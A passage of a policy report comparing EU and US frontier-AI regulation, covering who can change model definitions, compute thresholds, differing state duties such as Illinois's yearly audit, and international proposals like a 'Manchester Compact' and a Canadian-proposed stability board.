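| Who can update it | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | State legislatures | Under Secretary, upwards only; otherwise Congress | Federal agencies, in secret |
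| Enforcer | AI Office for models; AI Office or national authorities for systems | State authorities | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general; Secretary of Commerce for emergency orders | None |

The EU can change its definitions more easily than the American states can, but it has done so less than its critics wanted. The states depend on slower procedures, yet New York replaced its cost-based test with California's revenue test before its law had taken effect. Developers can therefore infer little about how soon a definition will change from the legal power to update it.

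In September, Stan (2026) reported in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* that Virkkunen has argued the United States is reaching the same protections as Europe through its courts and state laws. This is partly true, since both sides now require some developers to publish or document how they handle severe risks, and California has sued OpenAI over an attack that the Commission is also investigating. But the developer of L still has duties for systemic risk in Europe and none under the American safety laws.

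### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts. Regulators do not know how many models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations have dangerous abilities, or how quickly those abilities spread to smaller models. They could find out by testing a sample of models in that range with good tools and enough running time. If none of the models could carry out a serious cyberattack or help a novice make a weapon, the case for raising the EU's threshold would be stronger. If several could, the American threshold would look too high.

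Whether American developers face a patchwork of state rules is also partly a question of fact. The criticism is weak for the definitions, because California, New York and Illinois use almost the same ones, but stronger for the duties, because only Illinois requires a yearly audit. A company could estimate the cost of these differences by counting the extra reports, audits and staff.

Test results cannot settle who should make the rules. Carson and Obernolte might agree on every fact about M and still disagree about whether California should be allowed to regulate it. Carson wants states to act when Congress has not, while Obernolte wants one set of rules for the whole country. In the EU, a government could accept the Commission's technical analysis and still think Parliament and the Council should decide how many companies the top tier covers.

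The remaining disagreement is about who should bear the consequences of mistakes. France and Germany want a higher threshold so that fewer firms pay for evaluations and security that may prove unnecessary. But a higher threshold also makes it more likely that a dangerous model escapes scrutiny, and the people it harms may never have used it. The FRONTIER Act's one-way threshold similarly favours small developers. Lawmakers can defend either choice, but those who call a threshold "outdated" without specifying whom the new one would protect have addressed only part of the decision.

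### International proposals

After the midterms, the EU also renewed its push for a global pact on AI, hoping that a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies would help. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders. Uuk reports that Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI and that the signatories of the November open letter want the EU to support it.

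On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the prime minister's office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. This list doesn't specify which models, systems or companies the duties would apply to. Neither does the EU's aim of a global pact or Canada's idea of a board.

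Diplomats may prefer it that way, since governments can agree on human control more easily than on a threshold number of operations. But governments would still need a common definition to compare what each country had done. If they promised to report incidents involving "advanced" models, the EU could apply the promise to L while the United States left it out.
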